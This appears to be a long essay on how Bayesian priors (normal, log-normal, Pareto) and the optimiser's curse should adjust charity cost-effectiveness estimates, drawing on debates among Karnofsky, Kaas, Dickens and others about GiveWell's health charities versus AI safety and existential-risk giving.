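Karnofsky's second GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, asked what happens when a donor collects more evidence. Suppose that *K* people estimate the same charity independently, and that each arrives at *X* with an error of *X*. Averaging their results divides the error by the square root of *K*, and the posterior mean becomes

*KX*/(*X*² + *K*)

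This reaches its highest value when *X* is the square root of *K*, and that value is half the square root of *K*.

| Estimate *X* | 1 estimate | 4 estimates | 16 estimates | 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

A donor who has a hundred estimates does well to look for the charity with the highest *X*, at least up to 10. But the donor gains little from a high *X* if there is only one estimate, and should look for more evidence. This is why GiveWell used its estimates only as a threshold.

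The estimates have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Karnofsky warned that different formal estimates tend to use the same background data and simplifications. If the errors of every two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, then any number of estimates together give less information than two independent ones, and the posterior mean can't rise above about 0.7. Two calculations for AI safety that take the probability of catastrophe from the same survey will share its errors. Karnofsky instead suggested asking critical questions about a charity and looking for places where its story could turn out to be false. He counted each confirmation as something like an extra estimate, though with less weight than a fully independent one.

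In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas added that the strength of the evidence matters, not the number of sources in itself. Two observations that are each twice as likely if a charity is excellent together count as much as one that is four times as likely. He also noted that repeated observations of a single step can help only to a limited extent while the other steps remain uncertain. For example, suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe and the effect of a grant on it are each uncertain by an order of magnitude. Their product is then uncertain by about 1.4 orders of magnitude. If researchers learned the probability exactly, the product would still be uncertain by one order of magnitude.

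### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Donors make the problem worse when they choose the charity with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their simplest example, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, it will be too high by about 1.5, and with a hundred, by about 2.5. Similarly, the firm that wins a building contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

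The statistician Andrew Gelman stressed in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice may be good even when people overestimate its value. If every option has the same prior and the same margin of error, a Bayesian adjustment shrinks all the estimates towards the average by the same proportion, without changing their order.

Shrinking the estimates can change their order when their errors differ. On the earlier scale, a charity with an estimate of 3 and an error of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 2.4. One with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3 has a posterior mean of 1. A donor who goes by the raw estimates picks the second charity, whose posterior mean is less than half that of the first. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* applies the curse to charities ranked by how many lives they save. The errors for bednets and AI safety differ enormously, so the curse can affect a donor's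 choice between them as well as the donor's expectations.

Smith and Winkler recommended correcting estimates with a Bayesian adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero however many options the donor compared.

### What happened to GiveWell's estimates

GiveWell's own estimates of the cost of saving a life through its top charities have risen over time. At the end of 2009 its top charity was VillageReach, which works to raise vaccination rates. VillageReach estimated that its pilot project had saved lives for less than $200 each, and GiveWell gave what it called a conservative estimate of $545. In 2011, GiveWell reassessed the pilot and decided that the Against Malaria Foundation, at $1,600 per life, had been the better choice. In 2012 one of its analysts found a problem in the bednet figures, and the estimate rose to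 $2,300. The figure for its top charities is now roughly $5,000.

Some of that rise reflects a change of charity rather than corrected errors. But it fits Karnofsky's remark about GiveWell's research in general, that the more his team examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. This is partly because a programme can go slightly wrong in many ways. Fathers may sell the nets, families may fish with them or hang them badly, and mosquitoes may become resistant to the insecticide. An analyst can dismiss each problem as too unlikely to matter, but ten problems that each remove 5% of the benefit together remove 40% of it. There may also be uncounted benefits, such as healthier people supporting their relatives, and GiveWell's analysts may not have searched for those as hard.

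This record is only limited evidence against large estimates for AI safety. The best available price per life rose about twelvefold between VillageReach's own estimate and the end of 2012. Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, cut by the same factor, would still imply a price of $1.50 per life. To bring her figure down to the level of bednets, a donor has to believe that it is much rougher than the early estimates for VillageReach, which is reasonable because VillageReach had at least run a pilot.

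Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism, argued that the optimiser's curse affects GiveWell too, because it will tend to fund programmes whose cost-effectiveness it has overestimated. Haber proposed simulating the full range of uncertainty for each programme and ranking them by a pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, that it mostly deals with the problem earlier, by reducing inputs it is sceptical of. For example, one trial found that deworming children raises their income as adults by 10%. GiveWell cuts that by 87%, to 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and the effects on schooling were too small to explain it. It accepts the results for preventive malaria drugs for children more or less as they stand, because several good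 trials agree.

GiveWell also found places where it hadn't been sceptical enough. To judge how far resistance weakens bednets, it had averaged tests of how many mosquitoes the insecticide kills, and in many countries the results ranged from 0% to 100%. Based on those averages, it reduced the value of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, so it may have sent too little money to Chad. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of child deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. But a trial in India had found that the rotavirus vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

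GiveWell admitted that it can't tell whether its cuts bring it closer to the truth, because it never observes the true values.

### Discounting twice

GiveWell rejected Haber's proposal mainly because it thought the proposal would penalise weak evidence twice, once in the inputs and again in the ranking. Kaas had made the same objection to Karnofsky in 2013. The formula assumes that an estimate is a raw measurement with no prior mixed into it. Kaas quoted a reader, Oscar Cunningham, who said that people who produce estimates have already used their own priors, so a donor should adjust an estimate only as far as the donor's prior differs from theirs.

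Suppose an analyst has a measurement of 10 with an error of 1, applies the standard prior, and reports 5. A donor who shares that prior should accept the 5. If the donor mistakes it for a raw measurement with the same error and applies the prior again, the result is 2.5. This mistake changes the answer most when the error is moderate. With an error of 0.1, applying the prior twice lowers the answer only from 9.9 to 9.8. With an error of 10, it lowers the answer from 0.1 to 0.001, but both mean that the charity is about average.

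It is often hard to tell how much of a prior an estimate already includes. Kaas imagined an analyst who shares the donor's low opinion of how charities are run but is more optimistic about everything else, or who silently drops any reasoning whose conclusion seems too good to be true. Salamon's four probabilities must reflect her existing beliefs about AI and research, but nothing in her chain represents how rarely one charity does thousands of times more good than another. A donor could fairly apply a prior about that rarity, but should not also lower each of her probabilities for the same reason.

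Kaas's case didn't depend on this objection. He thought an intuitive adjustment might well be better than taking an explicit estimate literally, and that the choice of prior mattered far more than counting part of it twice.

### Whether to do the calculation

Ord, who defended maximising expected value as a goal, agreed that raw estimates need correcting. He wrote that if somebody scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next, because the population averages 100. Giving What We Can still published unadjusted figures, partly because it had no adjusted ones and partly because adjusting them requires a subjective prior, which many readers dislike.

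David Barry, another commenter, tried to quantify the disagreement. He took a published figure of about $100 per life for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed that treatment at this price was at the edge of the top 5% of charities. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If it varies by only a factor of 10, the typical charity does so for about $260. Barry thought GiveWell had something like the wider range in mind and Giving What We Can something like the narrower one.

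He later realised he had forgotten to adjust the $100 itself. If that figure is uncertain by an order of magnitude, applying the formula to orders of magnitude gives about $670 with the wide prior and $240 with the narrow one. The donor with the narrow prior gives the estimate almost no weight but ends up more optimistic, because under that prior even a typical charity is nearly as good as the best.

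Karnofsky didn't want anyone to use the formula this way. He preferred bednets to deworming because deaths are easier to count than ill health, because several trials and national campaigns agreed about nets, and because malaria makes people visibly sick while the harm from worms shows up mainly in statistics. All of these reduce the error in the estimate, but he had trouble imagining a calculation that could sensibly include them. He thought he drew on far more experience than he could write down, and that a formal prior, limited to what he could name and justify, might be less accurate than his intuition. He conceded that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want.

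Amodei agreed that the mathematics was meant to show why raw estimates mislead, and that using it for a precise computation would be much harder. He compared calculating expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. A commenter, Jonah, replied that causes may differ by many orders of magnitude and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. This is a serious difficulty for Karnofsky's approach when one of the options is AI safety. People who have visited clinics may have a feel for which of two health programmes is better run, but nobody can tell by intuition whether a charity is 100 or 10,000 times better than bednets.

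Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, restated the argument without giving one prior a special place. There are usually several ways to judge an action, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar actions, and the more uncertain each one is, the less it should count. He compared two bets that each pay $100 if they succeed, one on a fair coin and one on a little-known company going public, which he estimated, with some guesswork, had a 50% chance. Each bet has a calculated value of $50. If only a third of his past investments had paid off, that record would suggest a value of $33 for the company bet. With an error of $15 for the record and $30 for the calculation, the combined estimate is about $36. The coin bet is still worth $50 because its calculation has no uncertainty.

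Karnofsky advised applying this correction to the final estimate of an action's value, not to the probabilities used to calculate it. GiveWell now does the opposite, on the grounds that its staff have a better sense of what effect on income is plausible than of what cost-effectiveness is plausible. That makes sense for deworming, but for AI safety the inputs are no easier to judge than the result, since nobody has a sense of how much risk a grant normally removes.

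He also repeated that the adjustment doesn't rule out every charity working on a risk like human extinction. He wrote that a donor who gets to know the people and the issues can reduce the uncertainty enough to justify supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. MIRI asked him to add that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

The formula allows for this, but only slightly if the prior is normal. If an AI safety charity has an estimate of 1,000 on Karnofsky's scale and the error is also 1,000, the posterior mean is 0.001, which makes the charity about average. If careful investigation somehow reduced the error to 10, the posterior mean would be 9.9, far better than almost any other charity. But the estimate would then be about a hundred standard deviations from what the prior predicts, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply. A donor who trusted the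 estimate that much would have to conclude that the prior was wrong.

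## How far the tail of the prior reaches

Karnofsky's normal prior is easy to calculate with, but it almost rules out exceptional charities in advance. Kaas calculated in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that a normal curve is about 10²² times lower at ten standard deviations above the average than at its centre. Other priors fall more slowly at extreme values, and how quickly they fall determines how much of a very large estimate remains after the correction.

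### Three kinds of tail

Many small independent effects produce a normal distribution when they are added and a log-normal one when they are multiplied. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve in orders of magnitude, so charities ten times better than the typical one are as common as charities ten times worse. In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance that a charity's impact is at least *X* is proportional to 1/*X*ᵃ. If *a* is 1.5, every tenfold rise in *X* makes charities that reach it about 32 times rarer. In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) gave city populations and web page hits as examples of power laws, and thought incomes might be log-normal.

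The table shows how often a charity would beat one at the 90th percentile by a given factor. The normal prior assumes the average charity achieves almost nothing. The log-normal prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the Pareto prior has an exponent of 1.5.

| Times as good as the 90th percentile | Normal | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁷ | 1 in 90 | 1 in 320 |
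| 100 | 1 in 10³⁵⁶⁹ | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Effectively never | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | Effectively never | 1 in 6 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

Carl Shulman objected to the normal prior in the comments on GiveWell's second post. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones. Shulman also mentioned smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, in which Norman Borlaug's team bred more productive crops. Someone with a normal prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that either had done much more good than usual, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be far more probable. They would also gain little from GiveWell's research and might as well spread their donations over every charity.

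Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved, and said he had used one to keep the illustration simple. He thought a log-normal prior was quite defensible and would lead to the same broad conclusions. Ord replied that even a log-normal prior had too thin an upper tail to fit the eradication of smallpox and the Green Revolution. These examples count fully against a log-normal prior only if somebody could have foreseen the successes. Ord also pointed out that a log-normal prior assigns zero probability to a charity doing harm.

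### The log-normal prior

If the typical charity scores 1, the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, and one charity's estimated score is 10,000, the correction from the normal case applies to the powers of ten, which are 0 for the prior and 4 for the estimate. If the estimate is also uncertain by one order of magnitude, it gets the same weight as the prior, and the posterior is centred on 10², or 100. If the estimate is uncertain by two orders of magnitude, it gets a fifth of the weight, and the posterior is centred on 10⁰·⁸, or about 6.

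Those figures are medians, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible needs the mean. Ord illustrated the difference with an equal chance of saving 10 lives or 1,000. The midpoint in powers of ten is 100, while the average is 505. For a log-normal distribution with a spread of *t* orders of magnitude,

mean = median × 10^(1.15*t*²)

The posterior mean is therefore about 376 with the smaller error and 53 with the larger one. The prior mean is about 14, and half of it comes from the 1% of charities that are more than 200 times as good as the typical one. Even with an error of two orders of magnitude, the charity has nearly four times the expected value of one picked at random. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, an error as large as the estimate would have made it indistinguishable from average.

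Guy Srinivasan had raised the gap between mean and median in the comments on GiveWell's first post, and Kaas took it as a sign that log-normal priors weaken Karnofsky's conclusion. Karnofsky replied that he had redone his analysis with log-normal distributions and the correct formula for the mean, and that the results had not changed much. If the error grows with the claim, so that an estimate of 100 could be wrong by a factor of 100 and an estimate of 1,000 by a factor of 1,000, the posterior mean rises to about 22 for an estimate of around 500, then slowly falls towards 14. Karnofsky is right that larger claims eventually count for less, but the posterior mean falls only as far as the mean of all charities, which is 14 times the typical one.

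Srinivasan had also found a mistake in Amodei's mathematics, which gave the estimate error a mean of 1 and its logarithm a mean of 0. These can't both be true. If the error has a mean of 1, estimates of a charity average out to its true value, so most of them must be too low to offset a few that are far too high. The posterior means in the example then rise from 376 and 53 to about 1,400 and 440. Srinivasan redid the calculation with a mean of 1 and still found it very hard to get a large posterior estimate when the error was big enough.

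In his 2014 essay, Karnofsky said he used medians because distributions with extremely thick tails have unrealistically high means. He added that his qualitative points also held for means. But a donor who ranks charities by their medians gives no credit for rare, enormous successes, and the case for AI safety depends partly on those.

### What spread to assume

David Barry's calculation also used a log-normal prior, with treatment at $100 per life at the edge of the top 5% of charities. That edge is 1.65 standard deviations above the median, so the wider the spread, the further above $100 the typical charity's cost per life is. Barry worked out this typical cost for four spreads. The last column uses his assumptions to show how rare a charity as good as Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar would be.

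| Factor covering the middle 95% of charities | Typical cost per life | Charities saving at least eight lives per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $260 | 1 in 5 × 10³⁹ |
| 100 | $670 | 1 in 22 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,700 | 1 in 60 million |
| 10,000 | $4,500 | 1 in 370,000 |

The typical cost changes by a factor of 17 from the top row to the bottom, while the frequency of extraordinary charities changes by a factor of about 10³⁴. The change in typical cost matters more for the health charities Barry was comparing, but a donor considering AI safety has to care about how often extraordinary charities occur. For that donor, a modest disagreement about the spread can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence.

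### Power laws and the 1/X test

Kaas tried a Pareto prior with an exponent of 1.5. He let *X* be the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10, which gives

chance of at least *X* = (10/*X*)¹·⁵

International aid that saves a life for $1,000 has an *X* of 1,000, and one charity in a thousand is that good. Kaas supposed that work on existential risk is claimed to have an *X* of at least 100,000, or $10 per life, which only one charity in a million achieves.

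Kaas did not think this ruled the work out. Most of those million charities aren't trying to do as much good as possible, so a donor can quickly discard them. The donor also only needs a list of a hundred candidates that includes the exceptional charity, because one success of 100,000 spread over a hundred donations averages 1,000, the same as aid. Finally, if people can identify a health charity that is the best in a thousand, they might be able to make a useful guess at the best in a thousand of those.

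The last of these arguments is the weakest. GiveWell can find good health charities because researchers have run trials, and nobody can run a trial for the second step. To raise a probability from one in a million to 1%, the donor needs evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Fourteen independent observations would be enough if each was twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Ruling out the donkey sanctuaries provides some of that evidence, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two organisations that both hope to prevent extinction.

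Karnofsky proposed a general test for priors in the comments on GiveWell's second post. He thought the crucial question was whether the chance of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than 1/*X* as *X* rises. It does in Kaas's example, where charities become 32 times rarer with each tenfold rise in impact. Each successive power of ten therefore adds about a third as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total comes to 30 lives per million dollars. If the chance fell exactly as fast as 1/*X*, every power of ten would add the same amount and the total would be infinite. If it fell more slowly, each would add more than the last.

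The test matters because a donor who learns nothing from an estimate goes back to the prior. If the prior has a finite mean, an enormous claim with nothing behind it can't raise the donor's expectations much above that mean, which is the result Karnofsky wanted. If the mean is infinite, the donor expects unlimited good from a charity picked at random, and the largest payoffs anyone can imagine dominate every decision. Karnofsky thought this was a good reason to reject such priors, although he said he had not proved that all reasonable priors with a finite mean support his conclusions. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, and that people shouldn't choose one because it leads to sensible decisions.

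Some models lead to power laws. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that somebody who understands essentially nothing about a research problem has no idea of the scale of its difficulty, and so needs a prior that favours no particular scale, which has to be a power law. He was writing about the resources a problem requires rather than about charities, but a research charity's impact depends on how hard its problem is. A single factor can also introduce a power law. For example, a small grant occasionally persuades a government to adopt a programme, and the grant's effect then has little to do with its size.

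Passing Karnofsky's test does not guarantee a large correction. If the prior is Pareto with exponent *a*, and a large estimate is uncertain by *t* orders of magnitude, then

posterior mean ≈ estimate ÷ 10^(2.3(*a* − ½)*t*²)

With a Pareto prior, the divisor doesn't depend on the size of the estimate. If the exponent is 1.5 and the error is one order of magnitude, the donor divides by about 200 whether the estimate is a million or a trillion. With a log-normal prior, the donor divides a larger estimate by a larger number. The table compares the earlier log-normal prior with the Pareto prior, which has a minimum of 1, using an error of one order of magnitude throughout.

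| Estimate | Posterior mean, log-normal prior | Posterior mean, Pareto prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 376 | 70 |
| 1 million | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 38,000 | 500,000 |

The Pareto prior discounts modest claims more than the other prior does, because it includes fewer moderately good charities, but it discounts claims less from around a million upward. Two donors with different priors could therefore agree closely about every health charity and still disagree widely about AI safety.

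### What the health data can settle

To estimate the shape of the prior, Dickens plotted the Disease Control Priorities Project's published cost-effectiveness estimates for many health interventions, which ranged from about $1 to $10,000 per year of healthy life. They looked roughly like a sample from a log-normal distribution. He did not put much weight on this because the list was too short to show the shape with any confidence, covered only global health, and included only interventions that had attracted enough attention to be evaluated. The estimates themselves might also be wrong.

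Errors in the estimates also make the interventions look more different from one another than they are. If the published figures have a spread of 1 order of magnitude and a typical error of 0.7, the true spread is only about 0.7. A donor who used the published spread for their prior would correct extreme estimates too little.

The data were not enough to choose a prior, so Dickens also worked backwards from his own judgements. At the time, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation was 11 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. Dickens thought the evidence for cash was stronger, and would have been indifferent between giving $1 to the Against Malaria Foundation and $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly. He then looked for priors that gave roughly this result, assuming errors of 0.1 orders of magnitude for cash, 0.3 for bednets, 0.8 for animal advocacy and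 2 for AI safety.

| Prior | Cash | Bednets | Animal advocacy | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate, no prior | 1 | 11 | 20,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| Log-normal, spread 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Log-normal, spread 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 419 | 10⁸ |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 34 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 743 | 6 × 10³⁰ |

The log-normal figures are medians, and the means are up to eight times higher, which makes little difference here. Dickens chose the log-normal prior with a spread of 0.5. The Pareto prior with an exponent of 3 matches his judgement about bednets at least as well, but it makes AI safety about 400 trillion times more valuable than the prior he chose. He rejected it because he didn't find it plausible that $1 for AI safety could be worth $94 quadrillion in cash transfers. He admitted that choosing parameters based on their results "begs the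 question a bit" and that none of his evidence was particularly strong.

His reaction to the $94 quadrillion is understandable, but a donor who doubts the raw estimate of 10⁴⁰ can directly dispute the vast future population it depends on. Choosing a thin tail instead hides the disagreement in the prior and leaves the donor unable to learn much from evidence. Shulman, commenting on Dickens's post, pointed out that astronomers have evidence about how long the Earth will be habitable and about the resources of other stars. This evidence bears on how large an impact can be, but a donor whose prior has a fixed shape can't use it. Shulman suggested mixing several shapes and letting the evidence change their weights. Dickens agreed that giving the Pareto even a small weight would greatly raise the highest estimates. Averaging his preferred result with the exponent-3 result, with a 10% weight on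 the latter, would raise the estimate for AI safety from 225 to about 9 × 10¹⁵.

More health data would not resolve this. In the first table, a charity 100 times better than the 90th percentile occurs once in 1,900 under the log-normal prior and once in 10,000 under the Pareto. Telling the two priors apart at that level would take thousands of accurately measured interventions, and they differ most at levels no health programme could reach. A malaria charity, for example, cannot save more people than malaria would kill. Kaas's analogy was that someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can expect the first swan in the southern hemisphere to be white, but not with odds of a million to one. Duffy's later comparison for Rethink Priorities included projects to prevent extinction, but she had to assume their effects, so her figures can't show how often such projects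 succeed.

### The discount that would change the decision

A donor can choose between AI safety and aid without knowing the whole shape of the tail. Counting only present lives, Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar is 8,000 times better than aid at $1,000 per life (Kaas rounded this to 10,000), so AI safety loses only if the estimate should be discounted by more than a factor of 8,000. At GiveWell's current figure of roughly $5,000 per life, the break-even discount is 40,000. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) extends the optimiser's curse from health charities to existential risk. The 50,000-fold discount in its title would turn Salamon's estimate into $6,250 per life, slightly worse than bednets.

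Kaas made the comparison with an all-or-nothing model, in which the estimate is either right or worthless. Aid is then better only if the estimate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The prior probability would have to be even lower, because people are presumably more likely to produce a high estimate for a charity that deserves one. If they are 100 times more likely to do so, the prior has to be below about one in a million. Kaas thought this factor was large, since ordinary local charities don't publish plausible calculations of extreme effectiveness.

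Karnofsky's experience suggested the opposite. He thought that many actions would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation but that few had turned out to be. Kaas replied that a few such failures are only moderate evidence. If each project had a 10% chance of visible success, there would still be about a 35% chance that ten projects would all fail. Fifty failures would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be about 0.5%, but neither of them had a list of such projects.

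Kaas's model leaves out the possibility that a rough estimate is partly right, and including it would favour Karnofsky. Suppose aid is known to be 100 times better than the typical charity. With the log-normal prior and a spread of one order of magnitude, Salamon's estimate falls below aid if it is typically wrong by a factor of about 140. With Kaas's own Pareto prior, a factor of 25 is enough. If the five numbers behind her estimate were independent and each typically wrong by a factor of ten, the combined error would be a factor of about 170.

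So a donor who counts only present lives can reject Salamon's estimate without using a normal prior. Under both of these priors, though, only one or two charities in a billion are as good as her estimate. Kaas would have called them extreme, since by an extreme prior he meant roughly one with many zeroes. If the donor also counts future people, and 10²⁴ lives are at stake, as in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the required discount grows by another factor of about 10¹⁴, unless aid also benefits the distant future. At Kaas's $10,000 per present life, the asteroid search is a tenth as cost-effective as aid if only present lives count. It is as cost-effective as aid if humanity's whole future is worth ten times as much as everyone now alive, and about 10¹³ times as cost-effective if 10²⁴ lives are at stake.

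### Whether such a low prior is reasonable

Kaas tested extreme priors with a thought experiment about a magical coin. The coin always lands heads if humanity has an astronomically large future that people could lose and could act to protect. Otherwise it is fair. If it came up heads dozens of times in a row, most people would start to think humanity has such a future, so their prior can't have been low enough to cancel the stakes.

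Each time the coin lands heads, the odds double, so thirty heads multiply them by about a billion and bring a person who starts at one in a billion to even odds. Somebody who would be persuaded by dozens of heads can therefore consistently hold either of the priors that overturned Salamon's estimate. Under the normal prior, it would take nearly 12,000 heads to persuade someone that a charity is 100 times better than the 90th percentile. The coin is therefore a good argument against the normal prior but a weak one against the others, at least while the donor counts only present lives.

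Karnofsky argued that a low probability is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. If somebody announces that they will generate a random integer between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, some integer must have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. But if they then report that this integer came up, that one sentence is enough to raise its probability above 50%. The low initial probability reflected ignorance about which number would appear, and it didn't prevent people from learning the result.

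This answers the charge that low priors make people unteachable, but the comparison with charities is loose. Someone lying about the integer could have named any of 10¹⁰⁰ numbers, so a false report of that particular one was as improbable as the number itself. Someone exaggerating a charity's impact has an incentive to name a large figure, so the claim is much weaker evidence. A commenter on the Less Wrong copy of GiveWell's first post had drawn a related distinction. A prior can reasonably spread tiny probabilities evenly over a huge number of possibilities, as in a lottery. Yudkowsky's objection to the charts applies when someone puts nearly all the probability in one small region and the evidence falls outside it.

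Raising a low probability out of modesty can also mislead people. Karnofsky gave the example of a claim that a donation will save the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ lives. A donor who feels too uncertain to assign the claim a probability below one in a million would expect the donation to save the equivalent of 10⁴⁴ lives, and so would go from being confused to being nearly certain about what to do. Nor could the donor give every rival claim the same minimum probability, for the reason Thorstad gave about claims on the distant future. Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint about people who accept a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ at face value and then say that experts are too overconfident for any evidence to outweigh it, because they apply caution to the evidence but not to the prior.

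Shulman thought a thin-tailed prior led to absurd predictions about the world as well as about charities, a result he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, some work to protect that future, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely cost-effective. A normal or log-normal prior makes such charities almost impossible. It would follow that humanity is almost certainly heading for extinction or stagnation, which nobody should be able to learn just by thinking about donations. Someone who kept to such a prior while watching spacecraft settle the galaxy would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that the evidence was fake.

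Karnofsky was not persuaded. He pointed out that the risk of extinction might be low already. Or it might be high but fall only through a great many scattered actions, or through a few that would be funded whatever a particular donor did. In any of these cases, humanity could have a long future even though an extra dollar given to any charity today would do little to secure it. This is a fair answer for marginal donations, but it makes the case for a thin tail depend on who else is working on the problem and how much difference more money makes. Donors can investigate both.

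One such argument is that extraordinary bargains don't last. If somebody could save eight lives for a dollar, other donors should already have paid for it. Karnofsky believed that philanthropy had some mechanisms for using up such bargains, though weaker ones than he would like. Kaas allowed that these might be expected to reduce the returns on AI safety to roughly those on asteroid tracking. He suggested that they might have failed here because experts disagreed about whether there was a problem, the subject drew on many academic fields, and it sounded absurd. Work on smaller dangers also helps less with AI than with asteroids, since tracking small asteroids teaches people how to track large ones, while making today's software safe teaches little about a machine as capable as a person. But Kaas conceded that one would also expect all of this if the problem didn't exist.

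## Which actions the prior should describe

Log-normal and Pareto priors both describe how cost-effectiveness varies across a population, so a donor who has chosen a shape still has to choose the population. Karnofsky suggested more than one in his 2011 posts for GiveWell. He mostly discussed charities and actions in general, but he also wrote that people can start from the few actions in their own lives whose results they have seen. An AI safety charity belongs to both of these populations. It also belongs to the charities that try to do as much good as possible, and to the much smaller group that works on existential risk. Each of these populations gives a different prior.

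Kaas thought personal experience was a poor guide to global problems. People mostly see the results of small events that they can trace back to themselves, and nobody has watched an effect last longer than a human lifetime.

### Donkey sanctuaries

A reader of *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* pointed out that the United States alone has more than a million registered non-profits, so a one-in-a-million prior for an extraordinary charity is not absurd. Another reader compared this to guessing which of a million computer programs scores highest on a complicated test. The guesser has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but if they learn that only three of the programs were written to do well on that test, the winner is probably one of the three. According to a further comment, if the reference class is all charities, then "isn't a donkey sanctuary" counts as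 evidence. Kaas agreed and said that nobody can call a prior reasonable or unreasonable without first naming the population.

Suppose that ten charities in a million are exceptional, and that only 1,000 of the million, including all ten exceptional ones, try to do as much good as possible. A donor is looking at one of the 1,000 and has an estimate that is 20 times more likely if the charity is exceptional than if it isn't.

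| How the donor reasons | Prior | After considering the charity's aim | After the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from all charities | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 17% |
| Starts from charities that try to do the most good | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| Starts from all charities and ignores the aim | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Starts from the 1,000 and counts the aim again | 1% | 91% | 99.5% |

The first two donors have priors that differ by a factor of 1,000 but reach the same answer, because one treats the charity's aim as evidence and the other has already included it in the prior. The other two donors have made mistakes. Sceptics are more likely to make the first, by quoting how rare great charities are among all charities and then considering no evidence except the estimate. A prior based on a wide population does no harm if the donor then uses everything else they know. Kaas gave the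 example of running into an acquaintance in a foreign country. The prior odds against it being that person may be billions to one, but a good look at their face is enough to recognise them.

The choice of population also affects how much weight an estimate deserves. Kaas said that a plausible calculation of extreme effectiveness is unusual among mostly local charities. But nearly every existential-risk charity can produce one, whether or not its work is any good, so having one is very weak evidence that the charity is effective.

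Even if the choice of population makes no difference to a consistent donor, it matters in practice because donors need data to fill in the numbers. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* relies on estimates that cover only global health, and its author knew of no database with a wider range of causes. The World Bank has figures for education, but adding one field at a time seemed arbitrary. For existential risk, the asteroid search is almost the only project whose effect anyone can calculate from a base rate. A donor who wants plenty of data therefore has to use a population that barely resembles AI safety, because the ones that resemble it have almost none.

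### Past claims of enormous value

Karnofsky based his sceptical prior mainly on his impression that few actions with an enormous calculated value had lived up to it. Kaas suggested that such actions might include those based on religious claims about the afterlife or the end of the world, schemes for permanent social change, and attempts to intervene at important moments in nuclear arms races. Kaas thought a few failures were only weak evidence. A donor who starts at even odds between "each project has a 10% chance of success" and "such projects never work" would still give the first a 26% chance after ten failures in a row. Giving based on Salamon's estimate is worse than giving to aid at $1,000 per life only if the estimate has less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right, and the donor would need to see about 85 failures in a row to doubt it that much.

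Even 85 failures would count fully only if the projects had something in common with AI safety research. A failed prophecy is evidence about that research to the extent that it failed for a reason that also applies there, such as a group of clever people persuading one another of a story that nobody could test. Karnofsky would probably say that this is the risk, and his 2012 criticisms of the Singularity Institute were partly about it.

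Some items on Kaas's list are also hard to score. If somebody's work at a tense moment prevented a nuclear war, people saw only that no war happened, which is also what they would have seen if the work had been useless. Failures such as prophecies with a date would therefore be easy to identify in a list of grand claims, but some of the successes would not.

### Opportunities that others should have taken

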